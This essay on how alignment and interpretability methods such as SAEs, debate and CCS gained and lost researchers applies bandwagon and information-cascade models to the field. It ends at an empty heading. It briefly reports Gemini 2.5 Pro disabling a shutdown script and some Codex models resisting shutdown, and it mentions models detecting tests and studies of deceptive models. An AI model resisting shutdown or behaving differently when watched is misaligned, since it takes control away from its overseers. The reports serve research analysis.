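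Mentors can also lead people away from a popular method. *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited*, a mentor's list of project ideas, recommends studying small models that reason in writing before they answer. It suggests keeping the first part of a model's reasoning, letting the model write the rest several times, and checking whether it reaches the same answer. This requires a cheap model that newcomers can run themselves, but no SAE or access to the model's activations, so the practical advantages of a short project remain much the same.

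### What fellows give back

When many newcomers work on the same method, they can produce many similar papers. Researchers who study scientific bandwagons try to explain why people might keep working on a method after the evidence no longer supports it. But people who use the same models and tools can also repeat one another's experiments, notice when a result depends on a weak baseline, and learn skills they can use on other methods.

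The mentoring that helped to spread SAEs also produced some of the most careful evidence against one of their main uses. The best example is the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which tested SAE probes on 113 tasks and found no overall advantage. MATS lists the paper among its fellows' work and names Joshua Engels as the fellow. The other authors included Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had designed an improved SAE. Engels later worked with both at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study on linear probes for Gemini.

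## Announcing that a method is no longer a priority

On March 26, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) that it would do less work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. The team would keep SAEs as a tool and turn to comparing models with one another, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. Most other researchers who got poor results from SAEs published them without saying what they would work on next.

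The team relied on its own "disheartening" probing results, the study of 113 tasks, the unlearning study and AxBench. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The successes they knew of mostly involved easy concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text).

This evidence was less independent than it looks. Members of the team had co-written both the study of 113 tasks and the unlearning study, although the announcement describes both as external. Only AxBench came from an entirely separate group. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but it means they don't represent four separate groups giving up on SAEs.

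The team also advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less time on improving reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks, or on making them much cheaper to train. It said it might return to SAEs if it found a "particularly important and tractable" direction, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws.

### What others took the team to have said

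The announcement says that SAEs aren't useless and that other people should still work on them. Its most quoted judgement, that the field had put too much into SAEs, is speculation. The body of the announcement describes the field as "somewhat over invested", but the summary at the top leaves out "somewhat".

agarriga later called the announcement the apparent turning point for SAEs and wrote that the team was "stopping work on them" and moving to probes. The team had not said it would stop, and it released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in December 2025. Its list of new directions didn't include probes, although it recommended them for monitoring.

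In July 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The introduction says that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability, the hope of understanding models deeply and reliably, is "probably dead". That claim is not about SAEs, but someone who had heard about the March decision could easily think it was. The episode's summary gives a milder version of Nanda's view, that interpretability had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

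### The wider change in December 2025

Nanda had already called for "a pragmatic perspective" earlier in 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In December, the team adopted this as its strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gives up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. This is a much larger change than doing less research on one tool. The team's main reasons were that it was disappointed with progress towards that goal and that newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

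It also admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work during 2024. It had worked on improving reconstruction without knowing what a better score would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the statement appeared, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

To avoid repeating this, the team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, then chooses a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is a downstream task where success should also make researchers more confident about the larger goal.

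Researchers can still explore without a task in mind, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers who want to continue after that without a proxy task should set a new deadline, and do so only once.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods before elaborate ones. It had studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down did, it always complied, so they ended the project without examining the model's activations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

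The statement includes a good counterexample to its own advice. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which led to practical tests such as whether strengthening it helps a model resist jailbreaks. The DeepMind team accepted that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. It thought that Lindsey's team could work with looser rules because of its early access to new models and unusually good judgement, and that most readers had neither. That may be right, but inexperienced people can't develop such judgement if they always stop after two weeks.

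### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's largest SAE, replied within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares simple methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows a programmer what the program is doing at each step. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks a fix is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

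The sharpest disagreement is over how to measure progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Gao thinks researchers can measure understanding directly. They could explain when part of a model becomes active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues used a test like this on individual neurons in 2026. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

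As evidence of progress, Gao cites a well-known circuit from 2022 that needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour. Gao's team could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that the approach can be extended to ordinary models.

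One commenter called full understanding unattainable, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all. The commenter added that if the aim is only to answer particular questions better, it is hard to see why anyone should call it ambitious. Another replied that simple methods may be more limited in what they can eventually achieve. When developers use a signal from inside a model to improve the model, they also make the model more likely to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, though nobody has yet shown that it is.

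### Curiosity, planning and risk

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that magnified twenty times, and the Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could be used to spot distant ships. Bau notes that Galileo then looked at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to find, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been interested in whether the Earth moves around the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice to explore where important discoveries seem likely, though Galileo had no proxy task.

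In the comments on the December statement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that planning for impact discourages important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also complained that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve alignment and was producing evidence to persuade politicians instead.

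Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March announcement, replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements, and that such work could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo clarified that the objection was to DeepMind's new approach being mostly engineering, which could help only with luck and could also do harm. Ngo wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Shah accepted that any particular project might backfire but expected the work as a whole to be clearly beneficial.

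Researchers are unlikely to settle whether short projects or longer, riskier ones are worth more, because the answer depends on the value of an unknown breakthrough, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week project has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit, for an average of 0.2. A six-month project with a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 averages 5, or about 0.38 for every two weeks. If the breakthrough is worth only 50, that falls to 0.19, slightly less than the short project. The DeepMind team conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and said its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. It recommended practical work because it thought most researchers already preferred following their curiosity.

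In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues that once people accept the new approach, researchers who look inside models carry an extra burden and then have to compete with methods that don't. In Yogesh's view, only work that improves a score survives, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the change, gives the familiar warning that the more people optimize a proxy, the further it may drift from the real goal.

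The DeepMind team had anticipated part of Yogesh's objection. The team counts finding a model's hidden objective as a proxy task, and for work on understanding, it asks only for a correct, nontrivial prediction. This answers the objection for studies of how a model behaves, but less fully for new methods, which still have to be compared with baselines and may need years of development before they can outperform them.

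### Other exits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, has twice announced that it was moving away from earlier work. In 2020 it said that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed" and that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time and because policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. By December 2024, MIRI considered catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI.

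MIRI's January update describes the failed programme only as "engineering-heavy", so other researchers can't learn from it which ideas to avoid. The update includes a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength. She had co-written a 2023 paper on steering GPT-2-XL with "Love" and "Hate". One reader argued that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the problem, too few to show that it was hopeless. Another praised MIRI's humility but wondered whether staff hired for technical research could switch to policy.

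Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a more useful account of its failed attempt to train a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. It admitted that the project fell short and explained some of the reasons, including a mistake that another team could correct. Redwood had told contractors to find violent passages that its classifier rated as harmless as possible. They naturally wrote borderline cases, so the classifier got little practice with obvious violence and sometimes missed it. Outside critics blamed at least two of Redwood's later changes of direction partly on a lack of senior researchers, and said several people lost their jobs each time.

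| Exit | Main reason | What others can learn from the account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and SAEs, March 2025 | Evidence | Test results, remaining uses and possible reasons to return |
| DeepMind and complete reverse engineering, December 2025 | Strategy, informed by the SAE results | Mistakes, a new way of working and answers to objections |
| MIRI's 2017 programme, 2020 | Its leaders lost hope in it | Little about what failed |
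| MIRI's move to policy, 2024 | Strategy | The reasoning and a dissent |
| Redwood's injury classifier | Evidence | Specific mistakes in the training data |
| Lee Sharkey's group and SAEs | Theory | Doubts about how models represent concepts |

Sharkey's group began breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. agarriga attributes the move to the group's beliefs about what concepts are, which a better probing score might not have changed.

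Announcements like these are not yet a norm. A researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and had long been sceptical of interpretability thanked Nanda for the December statement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Nobody has counted the quiet pivots, and they are hard to identify from publications. A gap in a team's publications may mean that it has given up on a method, or that it is waiting for better models, as researchers on debate did for years.

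Some groups can also explain more easily than others why they moved away from a method. The DeepMind team says Google lets it choose its own research, and since 2024 the team has published informal updates that include negative results and work not ready for a paper. A student who needs a publication has less reason to spend a month documenting why a project failed.

### When others copy the exit

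A good announcement can save newcomers months of work. In the March one, Smith and colleagues suggested that other researchers could reuse a failed task to measure whether future SAEs had improved. They could have turned this into a clear condition for returning to the method, such as an SAE probe matching a linear probe on unfamiliar harmful requests, which would be much easier to check than "significant progress". The DeepMind team that studied CCS had been more precise in 2023, when its members put probabilities on their doubts.

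Without such a condition, people may copy the decision and ignore the reasons for it. Nanda is especially easy to copy because he helped make SAEs popular and then led the team that moved away from them. Someone who took up SAEs because he recommended them and dropped them because he moved on would not have weighed the evidence either time.

The December statement increases this risk by directing readers to another topic. It says that a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than SAEs, because fewer people have explored reasoning models. That advantage shrinks as more people follow the advice. The team said it was "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were working on complete reverse engineering, and it gave no estimate of how many should keep doing so.

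## Models of scientific bandwagons and how well they fit

Many researchers might take up or leave a method together because they are copying a respected colleague, but business analysts, sociologists, economists and philosophers have proposed other reasons. They developed their models while studying other subjects, from office technology to cancer, and did not design them to fit the six alignment methods.

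### Gartner's curve

Gartner's curve plots how visible a technology is as it matures. In Gartner's current wording, an "innovation trigger" brings publicity, and visibility climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and recovers along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption begins. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote that the plateau starts when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology, and that a normal technology takes five to eight years to get there. They expected most technologies to follow the curve because it reflects how people react, which they thought doesn't change.

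Gartner's hype cycle allows many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies go through them repeatedly, and "ghost" technologies work but attract too few users. Others become obsolete early or survive in a niche. With this many exceptions, it is hard to think of a history that would count against the curve. Gartner's analysts also place technologies on it by consensus, so outsiders can't easily check a placement.

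In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including tidal power and solar cells, they compared Gartner's account with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the approach and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. They still thought it useful to look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but not necessarily for the whole curve.

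SAEs fit the first half of the curve well, with a trigger in 2023, a peak in 2024 and a trough in 2025. Their use in audits might be the start of a recovery or a permanent niche. RLHF doesn't fit, because developers never stopped using it. It wasn't a fast-track technology either, since Linden and Fenn say those spread without much fanfare, and ChatGPT attracted a lot of attention. The return to individual neurons looks like a phoenix, but one could say so only after it had happened. A researcher choosing a project in March 2025 could not have used the curve to predict whether SAEs would recover.

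Linden and Fenn's practical advice is better than their forecast. They warn companies against investing in a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignoring one just because it has disappointed people. The second warning applies directly to overcorrection.

### Shannon on information theory

Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, in 1948. In *The Bandwagon* (Shannon, 1956), he complained that it had become too popular. Researchers were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics, attracted partly by its connection with computers. He thought people had credited it with more than it had achieved, and that its "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once they noticed that words like "entropy" didn't solve all their problems.

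Shannon expected many of information theory's ideas to be useful in other fields, but only after slow experimental work. He wrote that if a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, which has to be tested in many situations and can't be established by a theorem about decoders.

CCS is a close parallel. Burns and colleagues built its loss function from a logical property of truth, but only experiments could show whether a probe with a low loss had found what a model knew. The experiments with "Banana" and "Shed" showed that it often hadn't. Names caused similar trouble elsewhere. Calling a direction "honesty" or a latent "deception" applies a word from human psychology to part of a network, and the name is a guess until someone tests it on new cases.

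Information theory remained the basis of communications engineering after its inventor warned of a bandwagon, so such a warning doesn't mean the method will fail. Similarly, OpenAI warned in 2022 that RLHF would not be enough for AGI, but went on using it in its products.

Shannon also asked researchers to publish fewer papers and submit only their best work. That would reduce the number of weak papers, but it could also discourage short reports of failure. Smith and colleagues published their SAE results as an informal update, and other researchers would have known less if the team had waited for a polished paper.

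### A theory that comes with tools

Shannon described a bandwagon but said little about how one grows. The sociologist Joan Fujimura gave a fuller account in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), based on interviews, laboratory visits and documents. She defined a scientific bandwagon as a large number of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. The definition doesn't require the approach to be wrong or its popularity to end.

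In her case, the approach was to study cancer through oncogenes, normal genes that can change and make a cell cancerous. The theory came with laboratory techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. These took great skill in the mid-1970s, but by 1982 laboratories could follow a manual of recipes and order the materials by post. One group received so many requests for its DNA probes, which are used to find a particular gene, that a technician worked full time supplying them. The group eventually gave its stock to a national collection.

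Fujimura argues that the theory and the tools together made problems "doable". A problem was doable if researchers could investigate it with the new techniques, their laboratory had or could easily get what it needed, and the answer would satisfy an audience such as a funder or a journal. Researchers used the theory to choose which gene to study and to interpret the result. In 1983, one researcher described the work as identifying a protein, then cloning and sequencing its gene, and said money for sequencing was always available.

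The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created a category for oncogene projects in 1983 and counted 54, with $5.5 million in funding. By 1987 it was funding 648 projects with $103.2 million. Some of that growth may have come from relabelling, because the category was new. But NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, tracked since 1977, also rose about twelvefold in ten years. According to Fujimura, by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had. The approach now had its own positions, training and suppliers, and newcomers needed quick results to build careers.

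The superposition hypothesis and SAEs formed a similar package. The hypothesis offered an explanation for why single neurons were confusing and an idea of what to look for instead, and SAEs were a tool for finding it. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia later did much of what the manuals and mail-order probes had done for cancer research, and researchers always had more latents to study.

This helps explain why SAEs became more fashionable than linear probes, although probes take less compute. Researchers use a probe to answer a question they already have, while SAEs came with a theory that raised thousands of new questions and offered the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts. Debate had a theory too, but for years no language model could argue well enough for routine experiments, and few people worked on it. Steering vectors are a partial exception, because they spread widely with good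 tools and much less theory.

The comparison is limited because investment in SAEs began before the free tools appeared. Fujimura also studied only one bandwagon, and she left open whether packages of theory and tools matter in others. Her account describes how a bandwagon grows but doesn't predict when people will leave. The oncogene theory is still part of cancer biology, while a simpler method soon outperformed SAEs at some of the tasks researchers had wanted them for.

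### Promises that turn into requirements

Funders back research before anyone knows whether it will work, so they have to rely on promises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations supply much of the momentum in science and technology, particularly before a project has shown practical value. This line of research is now called the sociology of expectations, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) wrote an editorial about it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. One argument in this research is that promises can turn into requirements.

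Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, quotes a founding article of the field, according to which expectations attract allies and create "mutually binding obligations and agendas". She also distinguishes making a promise, which creates a duty, from a technology "showing promise", which means only that it has potential. Her example is a dispute over a book that described a technique for cooling the planet as cheap and easy. One reader took this as a promise, although the book went on to discuss the dangers.

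In cancer research, a new promise helped to meet an obligation that an earlier one had created. The US government spent heavily on research into viruses as a cause of human cancer, and by the 1970s critics were complaining about the lack of results for patients. In 1980 the National Cancer Institute decided to break up the virus programme. Fujimura found that many virologists then moved to oncogenes, which offered a closer connection to human cancer. The institute's director presented the oncogene discoveries as proof that the virus programme, which had cost almost $1 billion, had been a success.

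In interpretability, too, the hope that SAEs would make models understandable had become, by 2025, a demand for practical tasks that SAEs did better than other methods. Amodei also turned a hope into a requirement with a date when he set the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Kahn's 2022 headline about progress on "the alignment problem" fits Nerlich's distinction as well, because readers could take a better product's potential as a commitment to solve a much larger problem.

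But some promises attract no one, as with OpenAI's plans for debate. The sociology of expectations is good at tracing what happened after a promise succeeded, but is little help in predicting which promises will succeed.

### Following others against one's own evidence

A bandwagon can also form without promises, publicity or career incentives. The economics paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that careful people may copy one another because copying is reasonable.

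Suppose a new method is equally likely to be good or bad, and researchers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has a private signal, such as the result of a weekend's experiment, that is right two times in three. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

The first researcher adopts after a positive signal. The second would be undecided with a negative signal, since it would cancel the first, and would then decline. So if both adopt, both must have had positive signals. The third researcher gets a negative one. A positive signal doubles the odds that the method is good, because it is twice as likely for a good method as for a bad one, and a negative signal halves them. Starting from even odds:

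odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

probability that the method is good = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3

The third researcher should therefore adopt the method despite the negative signal. (If undecided people tossed a coin instead, the second adoption would be weaker evidence and the probability would be 5/9, which is still enough to favor adoption.) The third would also have adopted with a positive signal, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from this choice. The fourth and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third. In this information cascade, even a hundred adoptions would reflect the evidence of only two experiments.

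With these numbers, a bad method ends in a cascade of adoption one time in five. If a hundred researchers instead published their signals and followed the majority signal, they would adopt a bad method less than one time in a thousand.

New public evidence can easily break a cascade, because a cascade rests on little evidence. Before the next researcher gets a signal, the odds that the method is good are 4 to 1, however many people have joined. Suppose someone publishes a negative test that is also right only two times in three. The odds fall to 2 to 1. If the next researcher gets a negative signal, the odds become even and the researcher declines, so people's choices depend on their own evidence again.

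A more accurate test can reverse the cascade. If the test is right nine times in ten, a negative result reduces the odds to 4 to 9. A positive private signal raises them only to 8 to 9, so even a researcher whose own experiment worked should decline. Everyone then leaves regardless of what they found, and the field could overcorrect even though each person reasoned correctly.

This resembles agarriga's description of colleagues who flatly said that SAEs didn't work. Showing that a cascade occurred is much harder. The model assumes that people can see others' choices but not their evidence, and alignment researchers publish a lot of evidence. Burns and colleagues, for example, published the comparison with PCA that later undermined their explanation of CCS. People who read only the headlines might still have copied a choice, but showing that they did would require records of private doubts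 or successes that they ignored.

Researchers who leave a method without saying why fit the model's assumptions better, because others see their choice but not their reason. The model also assumes that a method's value to one person doesn't depend on how many others use it. But Fujimura's cancer researchers gained suppliers, skills and jobs because others used the same methods, and SAE researchers gained shared dictionaries and software. Some people may have joined because the methods had become more useful by then.

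### Credit and the division of labour

Even if everyone agrees on which method is most promising, it may be a mistake for all of them to work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). An extra person usually helps a crowded project less than a neglected one, so a community may do better by keeping some members on the less promising method.

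Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B. The numbers below are invented, and the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 58% | 20% | 66.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 56% | 26% | 67.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 32% | 66% |

If each researcher chose the method more likely to work, all ten would choose A, and the group would have a 60% chance of success. Kitcher pointed out that researchers could divide themselves better if they wanted credit, even if none of them were trying to help the group. Suppose the people on a successful method share the credit equally. With all ten on A, each can expect 6% of the credit. Someone who moved to B alone and had a 12% chance of success there would expect twice as much. People would keep moving until seven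 were on A and three on B, which is nearly the best division for the group. At that point, nobody could gain by switching.

DeepMind's interpretability team appealed to the same incentive in December 2025, when it recommended studying reasoning models because fewer people had explored them. A few researchers, including Irving, also stayed with debate through years when it was difficult to test, and Transluce worked on neurons while most of the field preferred SAEs.

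But the incentive to spread out works only if a crowd reduces each person's reward. A student or fellow usually needs a publishable result, and a hundred people can each publish one on the same method. Fujimura quotes a senior cancer researcher who said that young scientists joined the bandwagon because they needed data quickly for a grant application. Under those conditions, ambitious researchers gather around one method instead of spreading out. This seems closer to what happened with SAEs in 2024.

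### When results spread too quickly

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know each method's chances of success in advance, whereas Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates researchers who have to learn them. Each researcher chooses between a familiar method and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they think is better, share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs. If they all decide against the new method when it is in fact better, nobody produces further evidence about it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

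Communities with fewer connections reached the right answer more often, though they took longer. This can happen because separate teams are unlikely to all be misled. Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Five teams each try the new method ten times, and a team drops it if it works less than half the time. If the teams pool their 50 results, they have about a 6% chance of all dropping the better method. A team that relies only on its own ten results has about a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is only about 1 in 8,000. At least one team will therefore almost certainly continue, and it can later persuade the others.

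Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. Zollman found that stubbornness can protect a community as slow communication does, because stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular method. A community with both stubborn members and few connections may disagree for too long.

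*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how general the first result was and found that fewer connections helped only in a small range of conditions, where the problem was hard because there were few researchers, little data in each round or only a slight difference between the methods. The calculation above shows the same pattern. If the new method works 80% of the time, the chance that 50 combined results will mislead everyone is less than one in a million, so the teams lose almost nothing by sharing.

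Research on individual neurons fits the model most convincingly. As with the ulcer study, discouraging early results led most researchers to stop running the experiments that could have corrected them. But part of the delay occurred because the newer networks and tools that made neurons look better didn't yet exist.

The other methods match less well. Researchers continued to test SAEs after March 2025, and later work confirmed the main doubts about CCS. Debate may have survived its null result in 2022 partly because a few people were stubborn in Zollman's sense, but the method also had to wait for models that could argue. Reducing communication would be a risky remedy in any case, because it would also slow news of weak baselines, and nobody has measured whether alignment research falls within the narrow range where Zollman's result holds. Funding a few people to continue testing an unpopular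 method would preserve some variety without withholding results.

### The models against the six methods

No one has tested these models directly on alignment research, so the entries below are judgements about the order of events and the reasons people gave. A good match is weaker evidence for a model that could fit almost any outcome, a problem that applies most to Gartner's curve and the sociology of expectations.

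| Model | RLHF | Debate | CCS | Steering vectors | SAEs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, fall and recovery | **Misfit**: never fell out of use | **Misfit**: no clear peak | Rise and fall, no recovery | **Misfit**: steady use despite criticism | Rise and fall; recovery uncertain | Repeated cycle |
| Words outrun experiments | Fits the use of "alignment" | **Misfit**: inventors asked for tests | Fits the use of "truth" | Fits names such as "honesty" | Fits names given to latents | Partly fits "already clean" |
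| Theory packaged with tools | Partly: costly, but companies could pay | Fits: few tools, few recruits | Fits on a small scale | Partly: good tools, less theory | Fits best | Partly: new tools helped the return |
| Promises attract resources | Fits | **Misfit**: plans drew few people | Partly | Weak evidence | Fits | Fits the return |
| Information cascade | **Misfit**: strong public evidence of value | **Misfit**: few people followed | Possible but unproven | Unproven | Possible, especially on the way out | Possible but unproven |
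| Credit spreads people out | Little evidence | Fits: a few people stayed | Little evidence | Little evidence | **Misfit** in 2024 | Partly: Transluce continued |
| Early results end testing | **Misfit**: use and testing continued | **Misfit**: testing resumed with better models | **Misfit**: later tests confirmed the doubts | **Misfit**: testing continued | **Misfit**: testing continued | Fits best |

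## Did the cycles waste effort or explore efficiently?

Any field that tries new methods will back some that disappoint, so a disappointing method doesn't by itself show waste. The effort was wasted if the same people and computing power, used differently, would probably have produced more, and if researchers had good reason to expect this at the time. In late 2023, the people who would spend 2024 on SAEs knew that SAEs had found readable latents in small models where single neurons had mostly been unreadable, and they had very few comparisons on practical tasks. By 2025 it had become easy to say that they should have worked on linear probes instead.

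Economists and computer scientists describe such choices as a trade-off between exploitation (putting effort into the option that looks best now) and exploration (trying others to learn how good they are).

### One hundred researchers and four methods

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers for one year and four independent methods to choose from. The favourite has a 40% chance of being useful. If a method is useful, *n* people have a chance of *n*/(*n* + 25) of getting it to work within the year. The first 25 people have a 50% chance, and adding the other 75 raises it only to 80%.

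If everyone works on the favourite, the chance of a success is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. If 25 people work on each method, the chance depends on how promising the other three are. If each of those three has a 20% chance of being useful, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)³, or about 42%.

| Chance that each other method is useful | All 100 on the favourite | 25 on each method |
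|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 42% |
| 10% | 32% | 31% |
| 5% | 32% | 26% |

Spreading out is better only if the neglected methods are reasonably promising, which is also the condition in Kitcher's model. Concentration has another advantage, because a failure after a large effort is more informative. If 100 people fail with the favourite, the chance that it is useful falls from 40% to about 12%. If 25 people fail, it falls only to 25%, and someone should probably try again. The negative results on SAEs are fairly convincing because they came after a large effort. Far fewer people had worked on debate by 2022, so its null result that year was weaker evidence about the method.

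### Staff, papers and money

Filling in this calculation for real methods would require knowing how many people worked on each. The best public figures are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people worked full time on sparse coding, the category that includes SAEs. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry. Arb Research spent about two hours per entry on the 2025 edition, whose data give these figures:

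| Category | Full-time equivalents | Publications listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Steering and related work on activations | 20–100 | 15 |
| Extracting latent knowledge, the aim of CCS | 20–40 | 9 |
| Debate | No estimate | 6 |

The estimate for sparse coding rose in the same year that DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs. Publication delays and the method of estimation could each explain some of this mismatch. Between the same two editions, the estimate for people who train finished models to behave well, including with RLHF, fell from over 1,000 to over 500, although there was no sign that half of them had left.

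Figures for money are even vaguer. The 2024 review lists the public funding for sparse coding as "Millions?". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that tens of millions of dollars went into mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Adding the two staff estimates gives 60 to 150 person-years on sparse coding in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to $18–45 million, excluding the computing power used for SAEs, for which there is no public total.

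These sums are small for the AI industry. The time of experienced researchers probably mattered more, because the 2024 review estimated that all of interpretability had only "100+" full-time equivalents.

### Six months of learning little

The best evidence of waste comes from DeepMind's interpretability team, which judged in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its progress in 2024 was "much slower than it could have been" with proxy tasks. The team had adopted SAEs hoping to get a readable version of any activation. Six months after Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the team knew that SAEs didn't break on large models, but had learned little about whether that hope was realistic.

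The team learned far more from the tests on practical tasks, and doubts that it could have confidently decided to do less work on SAEs without them. Nothing technical prevented it from running a comparison on a simple task a year earlier, since linear probes were seven years old by 2023 and several groups had SAEs for small language models. But a poor result on a tiny model would have been easy to dismiss while people expected larger and better SAEs. The 2025 result was persuasive partly because the team had finetuned its SAEs on conversations and they still did worse than linear probes. Earlier tests would probably have saved some months of work on reconstruction, but not the whole year.

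This criticism is mostly about the order of the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team needs 12 months to refine a method and two months to test it against a strong baseline, and that 40% of methods are good. If the team always tests last, it spends 14 months on each method, or 35 months for each good one. If it tests first and refines only the methods that pass, it spends an average of 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.8 months on each method, or 17 months for each good one.

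An early test will sometimes reject a good method that is still immature. If it wrongly rejects one good method in four but never passes a bad one, the time needed rises only to about 19 months. It would have to reject almost four in five good methods before testing last took less time. This assumes the team always has another method to try. If good methods are rare, losing one matters more than losing a year. Debate would have failed an early test because no language model could yet argue well enough, so a failed test should sometimes lead researchers to wait instead of giving up.

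### Whether the field spent too much

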